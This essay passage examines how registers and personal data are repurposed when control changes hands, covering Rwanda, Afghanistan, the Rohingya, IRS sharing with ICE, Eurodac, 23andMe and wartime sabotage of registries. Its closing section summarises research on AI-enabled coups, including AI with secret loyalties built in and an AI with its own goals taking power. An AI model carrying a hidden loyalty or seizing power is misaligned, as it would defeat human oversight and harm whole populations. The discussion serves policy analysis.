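A commune's records would have been more useful for finding people at home. Organisers could have used them to estimate how many Tutsi lived in an area, and so how many men to send, and could have checked a list of names to see who was still missing. The monthly reports were like the US Census Bureau's block counts, and the yearly lists were like the names the Bureau was supposed to keep secret.

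There is good evidence that the cards mattered. Piton calls their major role in identifying victims well known, and survivors have testified to it. But Piton also writes that officials worried that Tutsi were using forged cards to pass as Hutu. People kept relying on the state's documents despite these doubts, though Piton notes that killers who doubted a card had other ways to check. A Hutu card may therefore not have been enough to save someone whom the men at the roadblock suspected. Without cards, these men would presumably have relied more on appearance and informers, and more often mistaken Hutu for Tutsi and Tutsi for Hutu. Ramapo College similarly writes, on a page about the cards, that ethnic identity cards do not automatically lead to genocide but make it easier.

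The evidence on the commune records is thinner. Seltzer and Anderson state that organisers used information from the register to plan the killings and help carry them out, but later in the same article they write that its role "has yet to be spelled out in detail". The register's role may have varied from place to place. In a rural commune, neighbours would often have known which families were Tutsi, as local people in much of German-occupied eastern Europe knew which families were Jewish. A list would have been more useful in a town, or where the organisers came from elsewhere.

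### Afghanistan

Between 2001 and 2021, foreign governments and international bodies paid for several large biometric databases in Afghanistan. A biometric record contains physical measurements, such as fingerprints and iris scans, that can identify a person who has no papers or carries false ones. When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they took over the government that had used most of these systems.

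Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022) examined six biometric data systems in Afghanistan. The systems had ordinary administrative or security purposes, and the evidence that the Taliban could use them varied between systems.

| System | Original purpose | Evidence of Taliban access by March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National identity system (e-Tazkira) | Issuing identity cards | A Taliban commander reportedly claimed to be using national systems |
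| US military system (ABIS) | Identifying security threats and vetting people who worked for the US | The Taliban captured handheld devices that held some of the records |
| Afghan police and army biometrics (AABIS) | Keeping criminals and Taliban members out of the forces | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Managing and paying soldiers and police | Sources contradicted each other |
| Intelligence service payroll | Paying intelligence staff | A former official said the Taliban had seized equipment |
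| Supreme Court payroll | Paying judges | Judges believed so, on circumstantial evidence |

Afghanistan's national identity system recorded people's religion, ethnicity, tribal links and profession. The army and police payroll also named relatives and two people who had vouched for each recruit. The US military system covered at least 2.5 million people in the country, including many who had only applied for work on a base.

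Some Afghans had expected the Taliban to obtain the data. A former deputy commander registered for an identity card as a farmer, explaining that "for years we knew the Taliban could get its hands on those records". Five of the six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had also concealed their profession when they registered. This protected them a little in the identity system, but they could hardly hide their profession from the office that paid their salaries.

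A UN employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system", because they were now the government. Having authority over the systems did not mean they could run them. Another source said the Taliban detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the systems to make the company continue its work, but the company refused. If so, the Taliban still needed help to use a system they controlled. A former government adviser said that ministry staff had lost access to the army and police payroll a week before Kabul fell, and the adviser's contacts believed that the United States had removed the servers from the country. However, an unnamed former official had told a journalist that the Taliban did have access.

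The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had seized some of the handheld scanners that US forces used to enrol and identify people. American personnel told Human Rights Watch that each device could hold at least several thousand profiles in its memory, including which US agency a person worked for. Someone who could operate a scanner could therefore use those profiles without connecting to the central database. A US special operations veteran doubted that the Taliban had the equipment to process the data but feared that Pakistan's intelligence service would help them.

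In November 2021 the Taliban detained a former military commander for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with such a device, which he recognised from his army training. They told him they would kill him if the scan confirmed that he had been in the military. The scan found no match, and they eventually let him go.

This is good evidence of what the Taliban wanted to do. It is also some evidence that they did not have a complete, working database, because an officer's record should have been in it. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* suggests that the match may have failed because someone had prevented misuse of the data. Alternatively, the scanner may have searched only its own memory, which would mostly have contained people enrolled in one area, or the commander's record may have been missing or of poor quality.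 We cannot infer from his release what happened to people who did match.

The other cases are less direct. One judge asked how Taliban members who came looking for her knew her mother's address, which she said was only in the Supreme Court's system. A neighbour or former colleague could have told them. Members of a Telegram group for Afghan judges reported that fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a judge at a passport office in Bamiyan. This would be a clear example, but the report is second-hand.

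Human Rights Watch also documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first two and a half months of Taliban rule, but did not trace these cases to a database. The Taliban had lists of names and photographs at checkpoints, but it is unclear where these came from.

Journalists had already reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were using biometric scanners to pick out members of the security forces on buses and kill them. But for most of the six systems, the evidence is too weak to support the claim that the Taliban "control" them. By March 2022 it was reasonably clear that the Taliban had some devices and were searching for matches, but much less clear how many people they had found this way.

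### The Rohingya refugees

In 2017 more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled a military campaign in Myanmar for Bangladesh. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them, recording fingerprints, photographs and family details. Refugees received identity cards, which they needed to get aid.

Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) that Bangladesh had passed refugees' details to Myanmar, the country they had fled, so that Myanmar could decide whom to allow back. Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, and Myanmar had agreed to accept about 42,000 people.

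Human Rights Watch and UNHCR disagreed about what the refugees had agreed to, though not about whether the data had been transferred. Almost all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Their receipts had a box recording consent to this, but were in English, which few of them could read. UNHCR denied any wrongdoing and said that staff had explained the purposes of the registration and had asked separately for permission to share data with Myanmar, and that people could refuse and still receive aid.

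By UNHCR's account, the transfer was not a capture, because assessing who could return was part of its mandate. The refugees say they accepted registration for one purpose and it was used for another. Twenty-four interviews can't show how often staff failed to explain, but they make it hard to believe that the procedure worked for everyone as UNHCR described. The complaint was about consent and the danger of forced return, not about Myanmar having used the data to attack anyone.

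### The case for registering people

A state can also harm people by refusing to recognise them. Myanmar had denied most Rohingya citizenship long before 2017, which left them with little legal protection. In Bangladesh, the registration that exposed their details also gave them a document they could use to claim food and other help.

The historian Simon Szreter argues in an essay for History & Policy that people without registration "barely exist" in law for their governments, a condition he calls a fundamental form of disability. When he wrote it, not much more than half of the world's children were being registered at birth. The International Union for the Scientific Study of Population says that 1.2 billion people still have no legal identity, and it is working with public health and legal researchers to make registers more inclusive.

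Szreter's main example is England, where parish registers of baptisms, marriages and burials probably began partly as a way to weaken the property rights of religious nonconformists. The registers later became a legal record that everyone could use, including to prove a right to poor relief under the system created at the end of the sixteenth century. Szreter thinks secure identity and local social security together helped the English economy develop.

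In a more recent example, South Africa's post-apartheid government introduced child support grants and distributed pensions quickly because it could build on the registration system of the late apartheid years. This was also a capture, though a benign one, and it often benefited people the old system had helped to oppress.

Szreter also disputes the view, common among historians, that registers give a central state control over its people. Keith Breckenridge, who edited a volume on the history of registration with Szreter, found that the apartheid state had only weak control because it collected enormous amounts of paper but could not manage it. Szreter adds that people being registered often find ways to shape the identity that officials record. The Afghan officer did this when he called himself a farmer.

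Szreter accepts that the Nazis used Dutch registers to round up Jews, and concludes that registration is neither empowering nor disempowering in itself. That seems right, but the benefits and dangers of a particular register need not balance. The benefits are regular and spread across the whole population, whereas the harm is rare and may fall almost entirely on one group. Even a register that has been useful for a century can cause such harm because of a single item of information it records.

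Many registers could keep most of their benefits without that column. A birth certificate or a child grant requires a name, a date of birth and usually the parents' names, but not ethnicity, which was the dangerous entry on the Rwandan card. However, Seltzer and Anderson observe that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups are among the strongest supporters of detailed data on race and ethnicity, because programmes to redress discrimination depend on it. Counts from a sample survey could meet some of that need without producing a list of names.

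The Afghan payrolls are harder to make safe. The most dangerous information in them was that someone worked for the courts, the army or the intelligence service, and an employer cannot pay its staff without recording who they are. The employer can still limit what else a new principal would learn from the file. The Supreme Court's payroll, for example, also held details of judges' families and the licence plates of their cars.

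## Do legal limits on purpose survive a change of government or owner?

A tax office has to know where people live and what they earn, so people's protection has to come from rules about who may use its files and for what. The US census is a discouraging precedent, because Congress lifted its legal protection in wartime. A stricter law protects American tax records, and a new administration has been testing it since 2025.

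### Section 6103 of the US tax code

Until 1976, a president could open tax returns to other agencies by executive order. The Watergate investigations revealed that Richard Nixon's White House had tried to use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) against people on its "enemies list". Congress responded by rewriting section 6103 of the tax code in the Tax Reform Act of 1976. As Judge Edwards (2026) explains in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the section makes tax returns and "return information" confidential by default, and no federal employee may disclose them unless the code provides an exception.

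There are exceptions for emergencies, terrorism and court proceedings, among other things. Three apply to ordinary crimes that have nothing to do with tax:

- With a court order, investigators can obtain information that the taxpayer filed. They must show reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime.
- With a court order, they can use tax records to find a fugitive wanted on a federal felony warrant.
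- Without a court order, the head of an agency can request information that did not come from the taxpayer, such as papers the police seized and passed to the IRS.

The dispute concerns the last of these, section 6103(i)(2). A request under it must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law involved and the specific reason the information is relevant. The IRS may disclose the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it only for that investigation. Judge Talwani writes in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026) that the receiving agency must also restrict access to the information, then return it or make it undisclosable when finished.

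An employee who wilfully makes an unlawful disclosure can go to prison for up to five years, and the taxpayer can sue for at least $1,000 per disclosure. But the taxpayer cannot recover damages if the disclosure resulted from an honest misreading of section 6103. Criminal cases depend on the Justice Department, which answers to the same president as the IRS.

### The agreement with immigration enforcement

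People who earn money in the United States owe tax on it even if they are there unlawfully. Those who cannot get a Social Security number can file with a number that the IRS issues. In 1995 the IRS said that these numbers were for tax use only and that section 6103 strictly prohibited giving the information to other agencies. Talwani notes that millions of noncitizens have relied on such assurances and paid tens of billions of dollars in tax.

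In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS to help locate about 700,000 people who had final orders to leave the country. The two agencies signed an agreement on 7 April that repeated the conditions in section 6103(i)(2) and required the IRS to send back any request that did not meet them. Ten days later, the IRS removed an instruction from its manual that had told staff to reject requests for addresses alone.

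ICE's first request under the agreement, on 5 June, covered "the full alien population" of 7.6 million people. ICE gave no tax years and warned that some addresses might be missing. The IRS rejected the request within two days. It also found deficient a second request for 7.3 million people. On 27 June ICE asked for about 1.28 million, and the IRS decided this request complied well enough. On 7 August it gave ICE the last known addresses of 47,289 people.

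The large difference between those two numbers is a poor measure of how well the law protected people. The IRS excluded anyone who had not overstayed a removal order by more than 90 days, because they could not have committed the crime ICE cited. But it also had to find each remaining person in its own records, and many may not have matched.

### Three lawsuits

Community groups, unions and other organisations sued to stop the IRS from sharing information with ICE. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) covers three cases, two of which reached the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit.

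| Lead plaintiff | What the dispute was about | Main rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Centro de Trabajadores Unidos | The agreement as written | D.C. Circuit refused an injunction on 24 February 2026 |
| Center for Taxpayer Rights | How the IRS carried it out | District court blocked the sharing on 21 November 2025, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the block on 8 September 2026 |
| Community Economic Development Center | The sharing and ICE's use of the data | Massachusetts district court barred ICE from using the data on 5 February 2026; the government has appealed |

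The government won the first case on the wording of the statute. Section 6103(i)(2) excludes from disclosure "taxpayer return information", meaning whatever the taxpayer supplied, and an address normally comes from the taxpayer's own return. But under the next paragraph, a taxpayer's identity, which includes the mailing address, "shall not be treated as taxpayer return information" for this purpose. On a plain reading, the IRS can disclose an address in response to a valid request.

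The plaintiffs replied that Congress added this paragraph because the IRS could hardly hand over a file about someone without attaching a name and address. A 1982 memorandum by the White House counsel and a congressional report from the same year support this explanation. The plaintiffs also thought it absurd to require an agency to supply an address in order to get one.

Edwards answered that the agency might have an old address and need a current one. The judge found the text clear and the legislative history mixed, since a Senate committee had written in 1981 that the section already allowed the government to obtain addresses of men who had failed to register for military service. The IRS's earlier view did not bind the court. The government's reading is therefore a serious one, and it has a reasonable purpose, because wilfully staying after a final removal order is a federal crime. The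 Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Tom Homan draws down 700 federal agents from Minneapolis* that it would use the tax data to enforce "long-neglected criminal laws".

This part of taxpayers' protection had depended on the IRS's interpretation, which the agency could change by editing a manual. The conditions in the statute were harder to get around.

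In the second case, the same appeals court considered what the IRS had actually done. If ICE supplied a name and tax number that matched a tax record, the software never compared the addresses. It only checked that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which did not have to be a real postal code. The IRS admitted in February 2026 that some of the addresses ICE supplied were incomplete, such as "Unknown Address".

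The request also named one ICE official as the recipient of all the data. The government argued that an official could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that began with a high-level view of the data. The D.C. Circuit found that the procedure probably broke the law on both the missing address and the recipient.

Estimates of how many disclosures were unlawful differ widely. District judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had violated the Internal Revenue Code "approximately 42,695 times", as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Judge Says IRS 'Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times'*. She counted every address the IRS released by matching tax numbers without checking the address ICE had given. The IRS counted only cases in which a check might have found a problem, and estimated that ICE's address was potentially incomplete or insufficient for fewer than 5% of the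 47,289 people. The appeals court upheld a preliminary order and did not finally decide how many disclosures were unlawful.

The two D.C. Circuit rulings are consistent. ICE may ask for an address alone, but it has to meet the statute's conditions for each person. When the government complained that the block hindered criminal investigations, the court called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

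In the Massachusetts case, Talwani doubted that ICE was really conducting criminal investigations. ICE officers normally decide during their first enquiries whether to seek a prosecution or to detain and deport the person, which is a civil matter. Talwani could not see how they would use an address for a prosecution but ignore it for a deportation. The government appealed to the First Circuit. At a hearing on 7 October 2026, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

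### What the law stopped, and what it did not

Section 6103 did restrain the new administration. IRS staff relied on its conditions to reject the two largest requests, and the November order stopped a programme meant to continue with regular disclosures. The IRS can still share information if it complies strictly with the section and gives the court advance notice.

But the first court order came 15 weeks after the IRS handed over the addresses, and ICE remained free to use them for almost six months. In that time, ICE compared them with its own list and found about 33,000 updated addresses. An official told the Massachusetts court that the data was on the government computer of one employee or contractor, that only this "lead architect" had access, and that ICE had not loaded it into its enforcement databases. The official also said that ICE had made the data available to an analysis team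 the day it arrived, so it is unclear how far the addresses had spread.

Kollar-Kotelly ordered the Treasury to make ICE restrict access to the data and, after use, return it or make it undisclosable. Talwani's order went further and barred ICE from viewing, copying or acting on it. These orders can limit the damage, but the D.C. Circuit recognised that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy". In June 2026 the Treasury's inspector general raised concerns about ICE's ability to safeguard taxpayer information, according to ABC News' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026).

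If an ICE officer is actually investigating someone, the law may only have delayed disclosure of that person's address. The officer's agency can make a proper request for it, which the IRS would previously have refused. The law now mainly protects against bulk requests, because naming an investigator and giving a specific reason for each of a million people would take an enormous amount of work. Congress could remove that protection too by amending the section.

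The penalties may matter more in future. The D.C. Circuit warned that the IRS was "now on notice twice over" about its 2025 disclosures. An official who repeated them would find it hard to claim to have honestly misread the law.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

The European Union applies purpose limitation to personal data in general. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organisations must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and can generally use it for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one.

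The organisation holding the data makes the first assessment. The GDPR requires it to consider five things: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Suppose the council with the pension register wants to write to pensioners about a new heating allowance. The purposes are close, and the letter is unlikely to harm anyone. Almost every factor would weigh against using the register to expel a congregation, especially as the GDPR gives extra protection to data about religion.

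The test has several exceptions. The GDPR treats further use for research, statistics and public archives as compatible, subject to safeguards. People can consent to a new purpose. A national or EU law can authorise an incompatible purpose if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect national security, prosecute crime, collect taxes or serve another important public interest. A separate directive covers police work and lets the police reuse data for another policing purpose if the law permits it and the use is necessary and proportionate.

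A government that wants to repurpose a register can thus try to legislate. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires data to be processed for specified purposes, and no national parliament can repeal the Charter. Courts can set aside laws that go too far. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. This protection still depends on governments obeying the courts and on judges finding the new purpose disproportionate.

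### Eurodac

Judges and legislators may well accept a new purpose, especially if each change looks modest. The EU has used ordinary legislation to add several new purposes to Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints.

The EU created the fingerprint database Eurodac by a regulation in 2000, and it began operating in 2003. The regulation allowed Eurodac to process fingerprints only to help decide which country should examine an asylum claim. If someone applied in Germany after giving fingerprints in Greece, a match would reveal the earlier registration.

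The European Commission proposed giving police access to the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and revived it in 2012. It argued that the fingerprints could help solve serious crimes and that police could already search a similar database of visa applicants. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the Commission had not shown that access was necessary. Because the database doesn't cover most other residents, police access also makes asylum seekers easier to connect with a crime scene, whether or not they commit more crime.

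In 2013, EU legislators adopted a change, effective in 2015, that let police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search Eurodac to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. They first had to search other fingerprint databases, and a separate authority had to check that each request met the conditions. Eurodac kept asylum seekers' fingerprints for up to ten years, so the change could affect people who had given theirs when the law allowed only the original purpose.

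A 2024 regulation widened Eurodac again, with effect from June 2026. It made controlling irregular migration and returning people to their countries part of the database's purpose. It also added facial images and more identity details, lowered the minimum age from 14 to six, and extended storage for people caught crossing the border irregularly from 18 months to five years.

Purpose limitation binds the officials who run Eurodac much more tightly than the legislators who define its purposes. Someone who relied on the database's original purpose in 2003 would have been badly mistaken about what it would become. The changes were not function creep in Koops's sense, because each was public and debated. Nor were they clearly capture, since the EU's legislators controlled the database throughout. The legislators did attach conditions to police searches, which is more than usually happens when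 a purpose is changed through an internal manual.

### The sale of 23andMe

The sale of a company tests its promises about how customers' data will be used. 23andMe sold DNA tests to the public and had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Their genetic data was among its most valuable assets. The main US medical privacy law generally does not cover such companies, so customers depended largely on 23andMe's privacy statement, consumer protection law and the genetic privacy laws of some states.

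23andMe had told customers in its privacy statement that it might sell or transfer their personal information in a bankruptcy, and that the statement would still apply to the information afterwards. The company had also reserved the right to change the statement, and a buyer bound by it could try to use the same right. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long treated major changes to the handling of data already collected as potentially unlawful without customers' consent.

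The FTC chair wrote to the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog that any buyer should expressly agree to follow the company's privacy statement. The bankruptcy court appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent.

Regeneron, a drug company, first won the auction for 23andMe with an offer of $256 million. The court then allowed another round of bidding, and TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. The judge approved the sale on 27 June 2025. California and a few other states still objected, but the sale went through in July without every customer being asked again for consent.

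TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy statement, keep letting customers delete their data and withdraw from research, and set up a privacy advisory board. It also agreed not to pass the genetic data on in a later bankruptcy or change of control unless the next owner accepted its privacy policies. That last commitment is the closest thing in the case to a *durable restriction*, one that stays in force after control changes hands. It came from negotiations over the sale, not from the original privacy statement alone, and someone will have to enforce it if TTAM runs out of money.

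The sale was also a fairly easy test of the promises. The buyer's founder had helped to build 23andMe and planned to continue the same business, so there was little sign of a conflict over what the data was for. We don't know how well the promises would have held under an owner who wanted to use the data in ways customers would have refused.

Unlike taxpayers and asylum seekers, customers could delete their data before the new owner took over. The company's interim chief executive told Congress in June 2025 that about 1.9 million had asked to do so since the bankruptcy filing. But deletion could not undo research that had already used their data, and most customers left their records in place.

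## Can the people who run a system prevent its misuse?

The IRS staff who rejected ICE's largest requests had legal support, as did the census director William Lane Austin. If that support is lost, the staff of a system can still refuse an order, carry it out slowly or destroy the records. How often they do so depends partly on what they want.

### Why officials cooperated

Seltzer and Anderson considered five motives that might lead officials to help misuse population data: ideology, patriotism, obedience or fear, bureaucratic opportunism, and professional zeal. Opportunism and zeal seemed to matter most in the twentieth-century cases they had studied. They name six men, all well regarded in their fields: J. C. Capt and Calvert Dedrick of the US Census Bureau; J. L. Lentz, who registered the Dutch Jews; Richard Korherr, Himmler's statistician; and Gunnar Jahn and René Carmille, who headed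 the Norwegian and French statistical agencies. The harm linked to them varied greatly. Korherr and Lentz furthered the Holocaust, while Jahn and Carmille are listed for proposing large new collections of data under German occupation or influence.

Henri Bunle, who ran France's small and poorly funded general statistics office, is a clear example of opportunism. In November 1940 the Vichy government, which ruled France under German supervision, gave Carmille a much larger rival service, which Bunle's staff resented. In March and April 1941 Bunle wrote first to the interior minister and then to the new commissariat for Jewish affairs, offering to centralise the information that local prefects had gathered on Jews. The government turned him down. Bunle seems to have been looking for work for his office and to have seen the persecution as a chance to get some.

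Zeal is harder to distinguish from ordinary professional ambition. Capt and Dedrick backed an unsuccessful wartime proposal for a national population register, which would have served statistics as well as the military. Seltzer and Anderson compare such men to German medical scientists who did not fully share the Nazis' racism but taught racial hygiene because they were glad to see their research become policy.

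Seltzer and Anderson warn that their cases are not necessarily representative. They chose cases in which someone had misused population data or tried to, so officials who quietly refused are likely to be missing. They also had to infer motives largely from what officials wrote and proposed, and people who work under an occupier have reasons to sound keen. The finding does support the more modest conclusion that a new principal may not need fanatics or threats to get expert help.

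Professional codes of ethics are one response. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted principles for official statistics in 1994, and several national societies have their own. Seltzer and Anderson think such codes can stop people from drifting into harmful work while absorbed in their research or careers, and can give them something to rally around when legal protection fails. Codes should help more with zeal than with opportunism, because someone like Bunle would have known what the commissariat was for.

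### René Carmille

Carmille is the hardest of the six to judge. He was an army comptroller with a background in military intelligence and a passion for punched cards. After the defeat of 1940, the armistice abolished the army's recruiting offices. Carmille founded a demographic service to prepare secretly for calling up a new army against the Germans. His staff put the records of about 2.5 million demobilised soldiers on punched cards. To update the addresses, they held a census of occupations in the unoccupied southern zone in July 1941. In October the service absorbed Bunle's office and became the National Statistical Service.

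Question 11 on the census form asked, "Are you of the Jewish race?" Lévy (*Justice pour René Carmille*, 2020) argues that Carmille accepted the question as a decoy. Vichy also required Jews to register in a separate census, and Carmille promised Xavier Vallat, Vichy's commissioner for Jewish affairs, that his machines would process the results. About 110,000 forms went to Carmille's offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges. According to Lévy, Carmille then delayed the work through spoken instructions. When the Gestapo arrested him in February 1944, his staff had not finished a table of anonymous totals.

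The table turned up in the statistical office in 1946. It gives the number of Jews by sex, *département*, nationality and occupation, without names. Nobody has found any tabulation of question 11. As far as anyone knows, then, Carmille's service never gave the persecutors a list of Jews.

Carmille's intentions are harder to document, because spoken instructions leave no written record. Touchelay (2010), in *La Société de statistique de Paris et les fondations de l'expertise*, describes the surviving archives on French official statistics in these years as meagre. Carmille died in Dachau in January 1945, so he never gave a postwar account. Gaston Marie, a close colleague who had helped build the files of names, wrote his obituary in the statisticians' journal. Touchelay thinks the journal's obituaries were partly meant to unite a divided profession.

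The delay could also have had innocent causes. Carmille's service was slow and made mistakes in other work. It was supposed to check each application for Vichy's new identity card in less than twenty days but took months, and one office gave Marshal Pétain's wife two identification numbers. Many of the Jews in the census had no number yet because they were born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed. This was a good excuse for delay, but it would also have slowed an official who wasn't stalling.

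Still, the delay looks deliberate, because the same service had organised the copying of sixty years of French birth records in about six months. In an extract from the book *Technology is Not the Problem*, the journalist Timandra Harkness dates the transfer of the Jewish census forms to 1942 and puts their number at 140,000. Even on those figures, Carmille had about two years to process far fewer records.

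His other activities also make sabotage plausible. According to Lévy, Carmille sent British intelligence models of the new identity card and of the machines that stamped it. His service used death notices to provide convincing cards for resisters, German deserters and Jews. In 1943 he obstructed the use of identification numbers on the forms for conscripting workers.

In a more dramatic story, Carmille tampered with his machines so that they could never punch column 11, where a hole would have marked someone as Jewish. Harkness reports this only as what "some say", and Lévy's admiring article does not mention it. The story may be a garbled memory of question 11, which was real. Carmille would not have needed to alter the machines, since his staff could leave the answers unprocessed.

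The two accounts also disagree about why Carmille was arrested. Harkness writes that the Gestapo grew suspicious because the register of Jews had not appeared. Lévy writes that the Gestapo was pursuing a spy network Carmille belonged to, after an explosion destroyed a German army communications lorry in Lyon. If Lévy is right, the arrest is no evidence that anyone had noticed the sabotage.

Seltzer and Anderson base their case against Carmille on what he proposed to build, and on this they have a point. He invented a 13-digit identification number, which France still uses, and had it printed on the new identity card so that the police could check the card against his files. In a letter of February 1944, the month of his arrest, he argued that the card would prove nothing without the number. His service and the police together drafted a law that required people to report every change of address,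 which helped him track reservists and the police track everyone. Jews in the Paris area were among the first to receive the new card, with the word "Juif" stamped on it.

Carmille probably seized the chance to build a system he had wanted for years, at some risk to people who had no say in it. He then seems to have used his position to keep one part of it from the persecutors.

We don't know how many people the delay saved. When French police arrested 13,152 Jews in and around Paris in July 1942, they mainly used the Paris police headquarters' own file of foreign Jews. That file does not seem to have drawn on the census forms sent to Carmille's service, so his delay could not have made it less useful.

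### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of a Dutch resistance group around the artist Willem Arondéus attacked the Amsterdam population registry and tried to destroy its records. As Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* explains, the group forged identity cards, and officials could expose a forgery by comparing it with the register. The registry also held data on more than 70,000 Jews, but the deportations had begun eight months earlier, so the attack came too late for many of them.

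TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* describes how the group did it. Six of the nine wore police uniforms, and Arondéus, dressed as a captain, told the guard they had come to search for suspects. They disarmed the guards, sedated them with injections and laid them in the grounds of the zoo next door. Then they emptied the filing cabinets, poured benzene over the papers and set off explosives. Sympathisers in the fire brigade arrived late on purpose and used far more water than they needed.

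The fire destroyed about 15% of the records. Many cards survived because they were packed tightly in their drawers, although water ruined a few thousand more documents. The attack was still useful, because the register could not be used for a long time and officials in contact with the resistance used the disruption to insert false entries.

A member of the Dutch Nazi party heard a talkative colleague mention some names and told the German security police, who paid him 6,500 guilders. The police arrested 21 people, and the Germans shot twelve of them, including Arondéus. TracesOfWar dates the executions to 1 July, and the Anne Frank House dates them to 2 July.

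Even a fire that destroyed all the records in Amsterdam would have left duplicates in The Hague. TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp* reports that from August 1941 a villa there called Kleykamp held a duplicate of every identity card issued in the country. A friendly official in a town hall could change a local card to match a forgery, but the German police could still consult the duplicate.

Some of the staff at Kleykamp were secretly altering documents to defeat these checks. According to the Anne Frank House, the resisters who asked for the building's destruction did not know this. On 11 April 1944, six British aircraft bombed the building in the middle of the working day and killed 59 employees, including some of those who had been altering documents. The raid made it much easier to forge cards and hide people, but by then the duplicates had been in use for more than two and a half years.

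### When refusal, delay and destruction work

The clerk in the pension town can keep the congregation's addresses from the new council by burning the register only if nobody else has a copy. When the Germans occupied southern France in late 1942, Carmille had his secret mobilisation files destroyed, and no other office seems to have been able to replace them. But the records that the Amsterdam group tried to destroy had duplicates at Kleykamp, and the Germans already had a central file of Jews and the municipalities' own lists.

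If the clerk openly refuses to search the register, the council can appoint someone else, so refusal works best when few people have the necessary skills. The Afghan company whose employees reportedly refused to maintain a system for the Taliban may have been hard to replace in this way. Carmille was easier to replace, because Bunle had already volunteered. If Carmille had turned Vallat down, the forms might have gone to someone who would have processed them promptly. This is a good argument for accepting such a job and doing it badly, but a willing collaborator can make the same argument, and it may be years before anyone can tell him from a saboteur.

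Delay is safer than refusal, but it helps only if circumstances change before the work is finished. France was liberated about six months after Carmille's arrest. Delay also requires superiors who can't judge how long the work should take, and Vallat's commissariat presumably knew little about punched cards. Delay was harder for Dutch mayors because Lentz's office understood the forms better than they did and sent back those with mistakes.

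Secrecy protects people who are quietly obstructing a system, but it also stops them from coordinating. The resisters outside Kleykamp could not allow for saboteurs they had never heard of. The more people a plan involves, the more likely one of them is to talk, as happened in Amsterdam.

### If AI does the work

In all these cases the new principal needed people's cooperation. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to govern, and these people can refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a leader would not have to win over the soldiers and civil servants.

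*AI-enabled coups* considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It describes three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people trust. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. A summary of the report names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that established democracies are not immune.

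Two other papers from 2025 make the same argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a dictator with an army and police force of drones and robots that put down uprisings without hesitation. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which is about AI systems that companies use internally before release, describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's newest model and begin to use it for their own ends. These are scenarios rather than evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Davidson and colleagues, so its agreement with them adds little support for the argument.

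An AI far less capable than a superhuman strategist could replace clerks. A current model can read scanned forms and turn them into a list. It might finish in days the work that Carmille stretched over about two years, and a commissioner who doubted the excuses for a delay could ask another model how long the job should take. Delay would then be hard to hide, and a clerk's refusal would matter much less.

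AI systems still need people to run the data centre, repair the machines and connect the model to the right files. This could even strengthen the position of a few specialists who are hard to replace. But a principal who needs twenty people instead of two thousand can choose them carefully and watch them closely. If Seltzer and Anderson are right about motives, the twenty would not have to be fanatics, because ambitious people would do. Many operators would also be further from the harm than a clerk who reads out names, and a technician who keeps the servers running may never learn what the model is doing.

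A second objection is that the principal would have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters who rely on AI systems to seize power would find it hard to have people check those systems. An AI with goals of its own could then take power instead. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control of the AI. An AI could also refuse to help if its developer trained it to and that training is still in place.

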